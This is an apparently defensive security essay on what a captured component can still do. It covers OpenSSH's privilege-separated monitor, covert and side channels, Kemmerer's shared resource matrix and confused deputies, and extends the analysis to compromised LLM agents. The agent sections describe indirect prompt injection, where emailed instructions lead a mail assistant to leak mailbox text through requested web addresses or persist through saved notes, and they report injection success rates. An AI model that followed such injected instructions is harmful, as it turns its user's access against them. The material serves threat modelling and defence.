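# What an attacker can still do from inside a privilege-separated or sandboxed component, and from inside a compromised LLM agent

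## What privilege separation protects and what its designers left open

Privilege separation splits a program into processes so that the part exposed to untrusted input has as little authority as possible. An unprivileged process, the worker, handles that input, while a small privileged process, the monitor, carries out sensitive operations on request. An attacker who exploits a bug to take over the worker still has to get past the operating system, which keeps each process out of the others' memory. A sandbox serves the same purpose from outside the program by enforcing limits on the files, system calls (requests to the operating-system kernel) and network destinations that a process may use. Engineers developed both techniques for ordinary software and now apply them to LLM agents, which are language models that run in a loop, call tools and read the results.

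Neither technique makes a captured component harmless. The component still runs on a particular machine and network address, alongside other processes whose activity it can partly observe, and it must be allowed some actions to do its work. A residual channel is any way to gain authority or move information that remains even when the isolation works as designed.

Privilege separation and sandboxing both apply the principle of least privilege. Saltzer and Schroeder (1975) gave the principle its standard form in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*: every program and every user should operate with the least privilege that the job requires. They also explained why strong protection mechanisms don't guarantee a secure system. Security is a negative requirement, meaning that the designer has to show that no unauthorised use is possible, which requires anticipating every threat.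 They warned that a designer who considers only the protection mechanisms may come to trust the whole system too much, especially when attackers can't break those mechanisms.

### The design, as OpenSSH uses it

OpenSSH is a free implementation of the SSH protocols, which let a user log in to a remote machine over an encrypted connection. Its server needs the powers of root, the Unix account with access to everything, for as long as a connection lasts, because it has to sign with a private host key whenever the two sides renew their encryption keys and create a terminal device when the user wants one. In *Preventing Privilege Escalation*, Provos, Friedl and Honeyman (2003) started from the problem that an exploitable bug in a server built as one process can give an attacker all these powers. They argued that a sandbox alone would not help much because it cannot see the program's internal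 state. It cannot tell whether a user has logged in, so it must always permit whatever a logged-in user might need.

In their design, each connection gets its own monitor, which runs as the superuser and creates a worker (the paper's word is "slave"). Before the worker accepts any data from the network, it makes an empty directory the root of its file system and switches to a user and group identity that nothing else uses. A pair of connected sockets links the worker to the monitor. The worker has no process privileges and no access to files until a user logs in (the pre-authentication phase), and then has only that user's rights (the post-authentication phase).

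The worker can send the monitor three kinds of request. Most requests in OpenSSH are information requests, in which the worker asks for a fact or result that takes privilege to obtain. For instance, when the server has to prove its identity, the worker sends the monitor a hash of the values that client and server have exchanged, and the monitor returns a signature. The worker never receives the private host key. To check a password, the worker passes on what the client sent, and the monitor reports success or failure.

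A capability request yields access to an object. Saltzer and Schroeder use "capability" to mean an unforgeable ticket that proves its holder's right to something. The only capabilities an ordinary Unix process has are file descriptors, the handles through which it uses open files and devices. When the worker requests a terminal, the monitor opens the device, which the worker could not do itself, and passes the file descriptor back over the socket.

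Changing the worker's identity is awkward because the worker should run as the authenticated user after login, but on most Unix systems only the superuser can change which user a process belongs to. So the worker exports its state (encryption keys, packet counters, buffered data and compression state) and exits. The monitor then creates a new process, which takes on the user's identity before importing the state. Because the new process unpacks the state, corrupted data in it does not endanger the monitor.

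Provos and colleagues model the monitor as a finite-state machine, so the requests it accepts depend on how far the login has progressed. At the start, the worker can request only the key-exchange parameters and the signature, each once. After the key exchange, the only valid request is to check a user name. Authentication requests then become available, and after login a different, equally short list applies. The monitor terminates if the worker sends a request out of order, so an attacker who captures the worker early cannot simply request a terminal. The basic design remains, although OpenSSH (2025) moved the authentication code into a separate program with its own address space.

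### What the separation achieved

Adding privilege separation meant changing about 950 of the 44,000 existing lines of source code and writing roughly 3,000 new ones. It caused no significant loss of speed in tests, where a login with compression took 0.777 seconds, compared with 0.775 before.

Of the 25,980 lines of code counted, 17,589 (67.7%) run without privilege. The count includes code from OpenSSL, a cryptographic library, and zlib, a compression library. About three quarters of OpenSSH's own code runs without privilege.

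They also checked the design against known flaws. An integer overflow in a function that processes network packets had let remote attackers become superuser without logging in; in the new design that function runs in the worker. A memory error in zlib might have had the same result, and no audit of OpenSSH's own source could have found it. Two other bugs, in the code for forwarding channels and for passing Kerberos tickets (a form of login credential), had let an authenticated user become superuser. Under separation, that user gains no additional rights. The last flaw, in challenge-response authentication, was also open to attackers who had not logged in. This is better evidence than most retrospective tests, since some of these bugs were unknown when the code was written. However, an attacker who exploits a contained flaw can still take control of the worker, though not the whole machine.

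The line count is much weaker evidence, and Provos and colleagues present it as a back-of-the-envelope estimate. They infer from it that two thirds of newly discovered errors will not lead to privilege escalation, assuming errors are spread fairly uniformly over the code. But attackers look for the lines their input can reach, and a captured worker can send input straight to the request handlers in the monitor, which is only 900 lines long. Nearly half of the privileged code (4,109 of 8,391 lines) belongs to OpenSSL, so the quality of that part depends on another project.

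A recent case shows that the proportion may matter little. In November 2026, certain Linux systems turned out to allow logins to some accounts with any sufficiently long password (Arghire, 2026, *OpenSSH Rushes Patches for 'SSHole' Authentication Bypass*). In an announcement reproduced in *OpenSSH 10.6p2 released* (Hansteen, 2026), the developer Damien Miller placed the root cause outside OpenSSH. In the 2003 design, the privileged monitor checks passwords, so an attacker with such a flaw can get the monitor to approve a login without first compromising a worker.

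### What a captured worker can and cannot do

In their security analysis, Provos and colleagues assume that the attacker completely controls the worker and can make any system call from it. They then consider what the attacker might try.

An attacker who controls the worker might try to send signals to other processes, or attach to them with ptrace, the Unix facility that debuggers use to read and alter a running program. The kernel blocks this because the worker runs under its own user identity. That protection holds only while no other service uses the same identity, so OpenSSH (2005) advised administrators to reserve an account for the worker. Workers for other SSH sessions may run under that same account, so the kernel protects them with a separate rule. It marks any process that has given up superuser rights, and only the superuser may then signal or trace that process.

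The attacker might try to change the file system, for example by creating a named pipe (which lets processes exchange data) or a device node (which gives access to hardware). But the worker's file system is a single empty, read-only directory, and she cannot leave it without superuser rights.

The attacker can also target the interface to the monitor by sending malformed requests in the hope of triggering a bug in privileged code. The monitor checks every request strictly and terminates on an invalid one, but the authors say only that this part needs a careful audit. She can also try to exhaust the machine's resources by starting processes or running long computations. Limits on the worker reduce the damage, but the authors otherwise treat denial of service as out of scope.

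Provos and colleagues concede that they cannot prevent the worker from opening local network connections and abusing trust relations based on IP addresses. An empty root directory restricts which files a process can name, but not which hosts it can contact. Network-address trust is the practice of granting access because a request comes from a certain address, host or network, without other proof of identity. For example, a database that accepts any connection from its own machine without a password would treat the captured worker as a legitimate local program. Provos and colleagues suggest using Systrace, an external policy tool that restricts the system calls a process may make.

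They also concede that the attacker may read the system time or the identifiers of running processes and use them to compromise a different service, for example one that derives a supposedly unpredictable value from them. The facts that a system publishes about running processes, such as identifiers, start times, memory use and CPU time, are called process metadata. Some systems export part of this information only through files, which the worker cannot open, and the authors think a sandbox may limit access to the rest.

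The worker stays within its restrictions in both cases. The weakness is in another service that treats a local connection as authorized or relies on public information being secret, so a reviewer who reads only OpenSSH's source will not find it.

The whole analysis rests on the assumption that the system-call interface is secure. A footnote gives a counterexample, a bug in OpenBSD's select call that had allowed an attacker to execute arbitrary code in the kernel. The kernel enforces user identities, root directories and the boundary around the monitor, so such a bug removes all three protections at once.

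A sandbox can block system calls that the worker never needs, which keeps an attacker from reaching the bugs in those calls, and it can block new network connections. On Linux, OpenSSH does this with a kernel feature called seccomp. OpenSSH (2026) made failure to turn on seccomp a fatal error, whereas earlier versions logged the error and continued. A sandbox cannot take away what the worker needs for its job. The worker must exchange data over its connection, occupy memory and use processor time, and other programs may detect this activity.

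### Side channels and covert channels

Thirty years before the OpenSSH work, Lampson asked in *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973) how much a program could give away by such means. He considered a customer who runs somebody else's program, the "service", on private data. Even if access control works perfectly, the service may leak the data to the service's owner. The confinement problem is how to prevent that.

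Lampson starts with obvious leaks: the service keeps the data in its own memory until its owner calls, writes it to a file the owner can read, or sends a message. A subtler leak uses the bill. The owner must receive a copy, so the service can encode a few bits in the amount. On systems that prevent a file from being open for reading and writing at the same time, the service can open a file or leave it closed, and a program outside learns one bit by trying to open it. With two more files as clock signals, the pair can transmit a stream of bits. The service can also vary its ratio of computing to input and output, and a concurrent process can observe the effect on the machine's performance. This channel is noisy and may be very slow, but with suitable coding it can carry a message reliably as long as the effect is not zero.

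Lampson used the term "covert channel" only for channels not intended for communication, such as the load on the system, and classed the file-locking trick as a storage channel. Later usage is broader. From here on, a covert channel is an effect, such as timing, size or resource use, that a sender inside the boundary deliberately uses to signal to a receiver outside it. A side channel leaks information through the same kinds of effect without the leaking party's cooperation.

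OpenSSH provided an example of a side channel in October 2026. All channels in an SSH session shared one compression dictionary, so repeated strings changed the length of the encrypted data, according to Help Net Security's *OpenSSH 10.6 enables a post-quantum signature algorithm, so experimental keys need replacing* (2026). An attacker who controlled the input on one channel could use those lengths to recover secrets from another, without help from anyone inside. The encryption was sound and the compression worked as intended, which fits a remark in *Architectural Implications of Covert Channels* that a covert channel is typically a side effect of trusted software functioning properly.

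Whether covert channels or side channels matter more depends on what the compromised component holds and what it can already communicate with. OpenSSH's worker exchanges data with the attacker over the network as part of its normal operation, so the attacker needs no covert channel to get data out. Side channels matter more there because they may reveal information about processes the worker cannot access. Covert channels are the main concern for a component that holds secrets and has no permitted connection to the outside.

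It is hard to stop a confined program from leaking any information. Lampson judged his strictest rule, that a confined program may call no other program, to be impractical. His alternative for covert channels is to let the customer determine everything the program puts into them and have the operating system enforce it, if necessary by slowing the program down or generating spurious disk traffic. He doubted that any rigorous method would identify every channel in a system of even moderate complexity. A less demanding option, for a customer who can accept some leakage, is to bound the channels' capacity, the rate at which they can carry information.

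### From the captured worker to the injected agent

*Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) describes agents as AI models that act for a user by repeatedly calling tools in a loop. The user states a task in ordinary language, and the model responds with a tool call, such as a search of the user's email. A surrounding program executes the call and adds the result to the end of the model's input, and the model uses this longer input to choose its next call. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) writes the model's step as F(p‖d), where F is the model, p is the prompt that states the task, d is the data, and ‖ means that one text follows the other. The data can also contain instructions. In indirect prompt injection, an attacker places instructions in content that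 the agent will read, such as a web page or an email, and the agent follows them.

*Kairos* (2026), which proposes controlling agents at the system boundary, describes a threat model in which the attacker wants the agent to use its own privileges on the attacker's behalf, for example to send out private data or change a record that the user never asked it to change. Security engineers call a program in this position a confused deputy, because it is induced to use its authority for a party who lacks that authority.

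A compromised LLM agent resembles a captured worker closely enough that Jacob and colleagues trace current defences back to Provos and colleagues. In many of these designs, a privileged model selects the actions, while a quarantined model with no tools reads the untrusted content and returns only restricted output. *Kairos* instead isolates the whole agent and puts a monitor at the boundary, so the agent takes the worker's place. In either arrangement, a reviewer can ask the same questions as for OpenSSH: what others grant the component because of where it runs, what it can observe, and what its permitted actions can convey.

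The monitor is harder to carry over to an LLM agent. Provos and colleagues could list the valid requests in advance because the SSH protocol fixes the order of a login, but an agent's task is whatever the user types. Christodorescu and colleagues describe an agent asked to comment on an issue in a software project and then, in the next message, to summarise it. The minimum privileges it needs change from one message to the next. If the designer lets the model decide what is allowed, the trusted part of the system becomes probabilistic, and an attacker can exploit the 1% of cases that a 99% accurate check gets wrong.

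The main limit of the analogy, though, is that an injected agent may not act on the attacker's text, whereas a captured worker runs the attacker's code and attempts every system call in it. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some successful attacks failed when the organisers reran them on the same model.

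Dziemian and colleagues treat these rates as an upper bound for attacks within a single turn, because the contestants could see the whole conversation and knew which action to aim for. In most scenarios, however, an attempt counted only if the agent's final answer also concealed the attack. Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, roughly twice its headline rate, and concealment is a secondary concern for someone whose data has leaked. The models are also no longer current, and the competition has run repeatedly since, most recently in August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

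An LLM agent's unreliable obedience to an attacker protects less than it seems to, because the attacker can try again. If each attempt had an independent 0.5% chance of success, 139 attempts would give better than even odds of at least one success. Real attempts are not independent (Claude Opus 4.5 withstood every attack in 24 of 37 scenarios), but Dziemian and colleagues point out that a deployed agent may process thousands of outside inputs a day. If the agent has a tool that runs programs, one success can be enough to put the attacker's own code inside the sandbox, where it carries out the attacker's instructions as reliably as a compromised worker does. *Kairos* assumes an agent that may execute arbitrary code. That is the right assumption for judging confinement, and the measured success rates are useful for estimating how often the confinement will have to hold.

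## How to list what a captured component can still use

The reviewer assumes that an attacker already runs code inside the component, then lists what the component can obtain, observe, alter and reveal while every restriction on it holds. It makes sense to look for authority before leaks, since an attacker who can log in to a database has no reason to infer its contents from faint signals.

1. Assume full control of the component. The attacker can make any system call or tool call open to it, in any order and with any arguments, and can skip every check in the component's own code.
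2. Ask who grants the component something because of its position or identity. Services that trust the host's network address belong here, as do files open to its user account and credentials that a tool applies on its behalf.
3. Ask what shared state the component can observe, such as process lists, locks, free disk space, error messages and response times.
4. Ask what it can change that a more privileged part later reads, for instance a log, a cache or a configuration file.
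5. Ask which of its permitted outputs an outsider can see. The size, order and timing of an output count as well as its content.

Chromium's *Threat Model And Defenses Against Compromised Renderers* follows much the same procedure. Chromium is the open-source project behind the Chrome browser, and a renderer is the sandboxed process that handles a web page's content. The document assumes that an attacker can execute arbitrary native code in the renderer and forge messages to the privileged browser process. For each resource, such as cookies, passwords, permissions or stored data, it lists what a captured renderer should be unable to do, what prevents it, and any known gaps. For example, a captured renderer should be unable to poison the JavaScript code cache, because scripts on other sites' pages use that cache. Under local files and browser settings, the list of protections contains only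 a note that the question needs research, which is still worth recording because it shows readers that the question is open.

### The shared resource matrix

Steps 3 to 5 must be thorough, and a reviewer working from memory will miss things. Kemmerer's *Shared Resource Matrix Methodology* (1983) describes a systematic search for covert channels that works on an English description, a formal specification or source code.

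The matrix has a row for each attribute of a shared resource, because two processes may see different attributes of the same resource. One may be able to tell only whether a file is locked, and another only how large it is. The columns are the system's operations. A cell gets an R if the operation references the attribute and an M if it can modify the attribute. For example, a write operation might check that the file is locked and that the caller holds the lock, then copy the caller's buffer into the file. Its column gets an R for the lock, the lock's holder, the identity of the current process and the buffer, and an M for the file's contents. In source code, any value that decides which path the program takes counts as referenced, even if the program never copies it.

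The next step, the closure, finds indirect flows. If operation p references attribute x, and operation q modifies x and references y, then p may reveal something about y, so p also gets an R for y. The reviewer repeats this until no new entries appear. In Kemmerer's illustration, a login operation references the password file and modifies a record of active users. A second operation references only that record. The closure gives the second operation an R for the password file, and someone then has to check whether the record reveals anything about passwords.

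Only rows containing both an R and an M can carry a signal. Kemmerer labels each remaining entry L if a legal channel already exists between the two processes, N if the reference yields no useful information, S if the sender and receiver are the same process, or P if the entry is a potential channel. His example system has eight file operations. Of the 28 entries he classified, four were potential channels, and they involved only whether a file is locked and which processes have it open.

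A potential storage channel, in which the receiver reads a changed value, becomes usable under four conditions:

- Sender and receiver both have access to the same attribute.
- The sender can force it to change.
- The receiver can detect the change.
- The two have some way to start and to keep their steps in order.

Timing channels also require a shared attribute and a way of sequencing events, but the sender must be able to vary how long the receiver waits, and both sender and receiver need a clock. In either case, the two processes must belong to different protection domains and have no permission to communicate directly. The matrix quickly rules out attributes that fail the earlier conditions. Kemmerer concedes that finding a workable sequence takes imagination and insight into the system.

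Kemmerer works through a timing example, but his matrix has no cell for how long a process waits. UT Austin's lecture slides, *Detecting Covert Channels*, overstate this limitation by saying that the method works for storage channels and not for timing channels. In Kemmerer's example, a process can give up the processor early, which modifies the attribute "current process". A process that reads this attribute learns only that it is running, while the information is in how long it had to wait. Locks raise the same problem. *MES-Attacks* (2022) describes channels in which one process holds a resource for a chosen time and another measures the delay in acquiring it. For each row, the reviewer should therefore ask how long an operation takes as well as what it returns.

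The method needs two further adjustments for captured components. First, Kemmerer's conditions describe covert channels. For a side channel, the victim only has to change the attribute in a way that depends on a secret, and the attacker has to know when to look. Second, Kemmerer sets permitted channels aside because access control is meant to govern them. For a captured component, a permitted connection may be the worst finding, so a reviewer who finds an L should go back to step 2.

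### A server that shares its host

For example, a server might let customers upload and download files. A worker with its own user account and an empty root directory parses what they send, while a monitor checks passwords and opens files. A billing service on the same host needs the customer database on another machine, so the database accepts any connection from this host's address without a password. The worker can open network connections, read the clock and list running processes through a system call. It can also ask the monitor to add lines to the server's log. A tool running as root scans that log and blocks addresses with too many failed logins.

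One column can represent all the worker's operations because the attacker controls the whole worker and can learn something through one operation and pass it on through another. Brackets mark the references that the closure adds.

| Attribute | Worker: any operation | Billing service: issue an invoice | Log tool: scan the log | Client: receive a reply | First finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Host's network address | R | R | (R) | (R) | Authority: the database accepts it as proof of identity |
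| Database records | R, M | R, M | (R) | (R) | Authority: the worker can read and alter them |
| Card details in the billing service's memory | (R) | R | (R) | (R) | Secret that other rows may expose |
| Process list | R, M | M, (R) | M, (R) | (R) | Potential side channel |
| Processor response time | R, M | M, (R) | M, (R) | (R) | Potential side channel |
| Server's log | M, (R) | (R) | R | (R) | Integrity: a root process acts on the worker's text |
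| Reply to the client | M | | | R | Permitted output that the attacker receives |

The closure adds 16 references to the nine direct ones, but most of them give an attacker no additional access. For instance, the log tool's indirect reference to the card details is harmless because a process running as root could read them anyway.

The host's address is the most serious finding, because a captured worker that connects to the database from that address gets the access intended for the billing service. Kemmerer's filter would discard the address because it never changes, so its row contains no M and it cannot carry a signal. A reviewer can find this problem by asking what other systems let the worker do because of where it runs.

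The closure helps by revealing a possible leak of the card details. The worker cannot read the billing service's memory, but the processor time used to issue an invoice may depend on the card data. Someone has to examine the billing code to find out. The log also needs attention because the worker can report failed logins that never happened, and the log tool will then block a customer who did nothing wrong.

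### An assistant with mail, web access and a sandbox

The other example is an LLM agent that answers questions about its user's mail. It can read the mailbox, fetch web pages, and run code in a sandbox that can connect only to a software package repository. It keeps notes between sessions and leaves files in a working folder for the user. An attacker sends the user an email containing instructions, and the agent follows them.

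It is also reasonable to assume that an attacker fully controls a compromised LLM agent because, as *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) points out, only markers separate the user's requests from tool results in the model's input. An agent can also do harm without obeying a hostile instruction. *SPA* (2026) describes an agent that carries out exactly the steps its user intended but takes the destination of a bank transfer from the attacker's data.

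| Attribute | Assistant: any tool call | Outside parties: send content, receive requests | Later session: recall notes | User: open the results | First finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mailbox | R | M, (R) | (R) | (R) | Authority: the mail tool uses the user's login; also the attacker's way in |
| Fetched web pages | R | M, (R) | (R) | (R) | Another way in |
| Requested web addresses | M, (R) | R | (R) | (R) | Leak: an address can carry text from the mailbox |
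| Package requests | M, (R) | R | (R) | (R) | Potential leak through a permitted destination |
| Saved notes | R, M | (R) | R | (R) | Persistence: injected text may steer a later session |
| Working folder | R, M | (R) | (R) | R | Integrity: the user's programs may trust its files |
| Answer to the user | M | | | R | Permitted output that may mislead the user |

The bracketed R for outside parties in the mailbox row marks the most important leak. No outsider has permission to read the mailbox, but the assistant reads it and chooses which web addresses to request. It can therefore put text from the mailbox in an address, which the server receiving the request will see. Each tool works as designed, so a reviewer finds the leak only by considering the tools together.

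The notes let the attack continue in later conversations. *Injection-Execution Dissociation* (2026) studies this kind of attack over four sessions, with the injection in the first three and the trigger in the fourth. A reviewer who examines each session separately would see no hostile email in the fourth.

### How the list goes wrong

The analysis covers only the attributes that someone has listed. The guide to covert channels in *The Rainbow Books*, a US government series on trusted computer systems, describes a test on Xenix, a version of Unix. A matrix built from the reference manuals missed about half the relevant operations for one internal variable and a third for another. An automated analysis of the source code found the missing operations. Kemmerer also warns that analysing an English description or a formal specification cannot uncover every channel, and advises repeating the analysis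 on the code. A reviewer of a hosted model or a third-party tool may be unable to do this because only the manual is available.

A contributor to Multicians, a website about the Multics operating system, gives a rule for finding missing rows: "any dynamically shared resource is a channel". By that rule, both tables above are incomplete. The server's table lacks the list of blocked addresses, which the worker can influence through the log and anyone outside can test by trying to connect. The assistant's table lacks tool descriptions. According to *SPA*, an agent's planner typically receives the names and descriptions of its tools in its input, so whoever writes them can influence what it does. *A Formulation of the Potential for Communication Condition using C2KA* (2014) points out that the matrix covers communication through a shared environment but leaves out external stimuli, so messages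 that pass directly between components need a separate list.

A list will also miss capabilities if it covers only what the process can do directly. Garfinkel's *Traps and Pitfalls* describes lessons from building Janus, a sandbox that intercepts a program's system calls. A program that is forbidden to open files can still create one by crashing, because the system may write the program's memory to disk. Other processes can also act for it. On Linux, a helper called nscd looks up user accounts for other programs through a socket. Access to that socket may expose sensitive parts of the system, and a hostile program that can create sockets in the same place can impersonate the helper and supply false account data. If one sandboxed program holds secrets and another has network access, a socket they share is enough to get the secrets out.

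The boundary should therefore include everything that acts at the component's request. In the assistant example, the tools that read mail and fetch pages run outside the sandbox. A reviewer who checks only the sandbox's network rules would conclude that the assistant can reach only the package repository, when it can also reach any web server through the fetch tool.

Not every channel on the list is a problem. The method can list channels that cannot carry a signal. In Xenix, for example, creating a new process alters the table of open files, but only by raising a count. *The Rainbow Books* explains that a sender cannot signal this way, though it can by taking up an entry in the table. Other channels are real but redundant. The guide calls covert channels irrelevant under access controls that let a program pass on its user's data at will, since hostile code can release the data through ordinary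 requests. The server's worker, like OpenSSH's, can reach the attacker without a covert channel.

How much a remaining channel matters depends on the size of the secret as much as on the channel's rate. Kemmerer's method revealed several channels in a secure network front end. Before allowing for noise, the worst-case rate was 5,000 bits per second and the typical rate was 20. At 20 bits per second, a 128-bit key would leak in under seven seconds, while a gigabyte of records would take more than 12 years. Even very slow channels can matter if an attacker can use them repeatedly. Garby (2026) notes in *The LLMbda Calculus* that most information-flow mechanisms tolerate a leak of at least one bit per run. One bit is negligible compared with the contents of a mailbox, but an attacker who could steer 128 runs and get a different bit of the key from each would have the whole key.

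## Requests to the privileged process

The worker has to send requests to the monitor to do its job, so an attacker who compromises the worker can send them too. She doesn't have to break the isolation, because the designers chose to allow these requests. They can help her because the monitor carries them out with its own authority, and its replies may contain information she couldn't get on her own.

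### Signatures without the key

Provos and colleagues kept the host key in the monitor, so an attacker in the worker cannot copy the key and use it after the connection ends. While she controls the worker, though, she can ask the monitor for signatures, which clients rely on as proof that they have reached the real server.

In the August 2023 version of the monitor's source file, *monitor.c* (Provos and Friedl, 2002), the monitor treats data of 20, 32, 48 or 64 bytes as the hash of a key exchange and signs it without further checks on its content. A hash doesn't show which values went into it, so the monitor cannot tell whether the hash belongs to this connection. An attacker who can intercept another client's traffic could submit the hash from her own key exchange with that client, and the client would then accept her machine as the server. According to a comment in the code, checking these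 requests is "not trivial" because the monitor receives only the hash.

Data of any other length must be a host-key proof, which shows a connected client that the server holds a particular key. The monitor builds the expected message itself from a fixed label, the session identifier and the public key, and terminates if the worker's version differs. This is the safer pattern because the signature cannot serve another purpose. However, the session identifier is the first hash that the worker asked the monitor to sign, so an attacker who already controlled the worker at that point chose the identifier.

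The monitor could check key exchanges in the same way if the worker sent it all the exchanged values. But privileged code would then have to parse more data from the worker, which is what privilege separation is meant to avoid.

### Limits on number and order

Before login, the monitor signs only once per connection. If an attacker's bug is reachable only after the key exchange, the worker has already used that signature. The 2023 code sets no such limit after login, because the two sides may renew their keys repeatedly during a long session. A user with an ordinary account who takes over her own worker can therefore get more signatures from one connection than an anonymous attacker can. OpenSSH 10.5 (2026) allows each host key at most one signature when the server answers a client's request for host-key proofs.

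An attacker who can capture a worker early in the exchange can get another signature by connecting again.

The monitor must also enforce any limit meant to restrain a captured worker. The 2023 code repeats a check on the requested key-exchange parameters "in case the child got corrupted". It also counts failed logins and terminates if there are too many, a case that a comment marks as "shouldn't happen", and it accepts requests for a terminal only if the user's settings permit one. Restrictions on which commands a user may run are harder to enforce this way, because the worker already has that user's rights after login. Provos and colleagues considered adding a third process so that the code handling network encryption would run without the user's rights. They thought it might help on servers that restrict commands, but judged its effect on security small and kept two processes.

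The worker sends log messages over a separate connection, and the 2023 code sets no limit on how many it may send. The monitor checks each message's length and severity level, adds the tag "[preauth]" and writes the message to the log. The tag helps only if the person or program reading the log treats tagged lines as claims from an untrusted process.

### The confused deputy

Limiting the number of requests does not help if a single permitted request can make the monitor use its authority on the wrong object. The standard example is a "nearly true story" in *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Users could run a compiler and name a file to receive its debugging output. The staff had also made the compiler collect statistics on how people used the programming language. To let it save these statistics, they gave it permission to write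 to any file in its directory, which also contained the company's billing records.

One user gave the compiler the name of the billing file as the destination for debugging output. The compiler passed the name to the operating system, which allowed the write because the compiler had the licence, and the billing information was lost.

Hardy shows why the obvious repairs fail. The compiler could refuse to write users' output to its own directory, but some users might have good reason to put files there. It could refuse the billing file by name, but someone would have to change the compiler for each new sensitive file. The code that wrote debugging output was correct when it was written and became unsafe only when the compiler received its licence. The underlying problem was that the compiler had authority from two sources, the user and the licence, and no way to specify which one it was using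 for a given file.

Tymshare added a system call for switching between the two authorities. Some applications soon needed more than two, and some kinds of authority had nothing to do with files. Meanwhile, the rules for opening a file had grown to include 14 "and"s and "or"s.

Hardy's remedy is to pass capabilities instead of names. The user gives the compiler a capability for the output file, and the compiler has a separate one for the statistics file. Each capability identifies a file and permits writing to it. A user who isn't allowed to write to the billing file cannot give the compiler a capability for it, so the compiler never uses its own rights to write there on the user's behalf.

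OpenSSH relies on the same idea when the monitor opens a terminal and passes the worker its file descriptor. Some old systems cannot pass descriptors and also require root to create a terminal. OpenSSH's *README.privsep* (2005) listed platforms, including OpenServer, on which privilege separation ended at login. According to the OpenSSH 10.6 release notes (2026), the process that serves a logged-in user on the affected systems keeps root's authority. It could therefore do things that the user's own rights would not allow, such as connecting to protected local sockets or listening on low-numbered network ports. As with the compiler, the request comes from the user, but the operating system checks the rights of the process. The release disables two forwarding options on these systems, and the developers plan to drop support for them unless someone finds an alternative.

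By passing a descriptor, the monitor controls which object the worker may use, but not what the worker does with it. A compromised worker can write anything to its terminal, and it can pass the descriptor on to another process. The monitor must still decide correctly whether to grant a descriptor.

Capabilities protect even less against requests that are dangerous because of the data they contain. A worker whose only capability was to sign with the host key could still request a signature on the hash from someone else's key exchange.

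### What the answers give away

When a client names a user, the worker asks the monitor whether that account exists and may log in. If the answer is no, the server continues the protocol but rejects every login attempt, so an outsider cannot easily tell an invented name from a wrong password. But the worker gets the answer directly. In the 2023 code, the reply for a valid user includes the numeric user and group IDs, home directory and login shell, with an asterisk in place of the password hash. The monitor accepts only one such request per connection, so an attacker testing a list of names this way has to compromise a new worker for each name.

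The monitor also puts the user's name in its own process title, or "unknown" if the name is not valid. Other programs on the machine may be able to read that title from the process list.

An attacker with no foothold on the server can learn the same fact, whether a user name exists, from how long the server takes to answer. OpenSSH had such a flaw, catalogued as CVE-2016-6210. A server normally stores a hash of each password and checks a login by hashing what the client sends. According to Mariš's *CVE-2016-6210 openssh* (2016), an entry in Red Hat's bug tracker, OpenSSH used a fixed, fake password record when a user did not exist. The fake record called for a hash based on the Blowfish cipher, while many systems used SHA-256 or SHA-512 for real users. When the client sent a password of about 10 kilobytes, the server responded faster for an invented name than for a real one.

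In the published attack, a remote client only had to send long passwords and time the replies. INCIBE's *CVE-2016-6210* (2017), an entry in a Spanish government vulnerability database, lists versions before 7.3 as affected. The leak came from the difference between two algorithms, so the fix is to use the same algorithm for the fake check and the real one, which makes them take equally long. A minimum delay before every reply can hide smaller differences if it is longer than the slowest check.

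Equal timing is hard to maintain because every login method and error path needs it. In July 2026, ten years after this flaw became public, an OpenSSH release fixed several cases in which the server did not enforce its minimum authentication delay. It also stopped the server from sending different messages for valid and invalid users under GSSAPI, an optional login method.

### Crashes as answers

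A crash can give an attacker information too, if the server replaces the crashed process with an identical one. Operating systems load a program's code and data at unpredictable addresses, a defence called address space layout randomisation (ASLR). Compilers can also add code that places a random guard value in memory and stops the program if an overflow has changed it. Both defences depend on the attacker not knowing the random values.

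Unix servers often create a process for each new connection by forking, which copies the parent's memory, so every copy has the same layout and the same guard value. If a bug lets an attacker overwrite the guard value one byte at a time, she can guess each byte separately, because the process crashes and closes the connection after a wrong guess but continues after a right one. She needs at most 256 attempts per byte, or 2,048 for an eight-byte value, whereas guessing all eight bytes at once would mean searching 2<sup>64</sup> possibilities. If every process had new random values, the bytes she had already found would be useless after a crash.

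A worker forked from the monitor starts with a copy of the monitor's memory. An attacker who captures the worker can therefore learn the monitor's memory layout without crashing anything, which helps her exploit any bug in the code that handles requests. She can also read any secret that the program did not erase from the copy.

The remedy is to load the program again after forking, which gives the new process its own memory layout. OpenSSH calls this re-execution. OpenSSH 9.8 (2024) removed the option to turn it off and split the server into sshd, a small program that listens for connections, and sshd-session, which handles each connection. The listener no longer needs any code for the SSH protocol. OpenSSH 10.0 split the server further by adding a separate program for authentication, sshd-auth.

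An attacker who keeps guessing can still get past new layouts. Release 9.8 also fixed a critical race condition (a bug that depends on the timing of events) that could let a remote attacker run code as root. Researchers had exploited it on 32-bit Linux systems with ASLR after an average of six to eight hours of continuous connections in the laboratory. OpenSSH warned that an attack might be easier on systems whose distributors had switched off the new layout for each connection.

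Splitting the server also creates problems, because separate programs do not inherit each other's memory and have to send what they used to share. A function for setting up new sessions stopped working for this reason, according to a developer's note of February 2025 in FreeBSD's source repository. Before release 10.0, a large enough configuration could prevent the server from accepting any connection, partly because the code assumed that the configuration would fit into a socket's buffer. Release 10.4 added stricter checks on the connection state that the processes pass to one another, to protect the server from a compromised sshd-auth or sshd-session. These messages need the same scrutiny as the worker's original requests. The newest version in OpenSSH's *Release Notes* (2026), 10.6p2 of 5 November, does not split the server further.

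### Choices for the reviewer

The reviewer has to decide how often the worker may make each request, and over what period to count. A limit per connection is simple, but the attacker can reset it by reconnecting. Since release 9.8, OpenSSH has also temporarily refused connections from addresses whose clients repeatedly fail to log in or crash the server. The refusal lasts, for example, 30 seconds, and longer after repeat offences. This slows down password guessing and attacks that rely on crashes. However, if many users share an address, one attacker among them can lock out the rest. An attacker with many addresses can spread her attempts among them.

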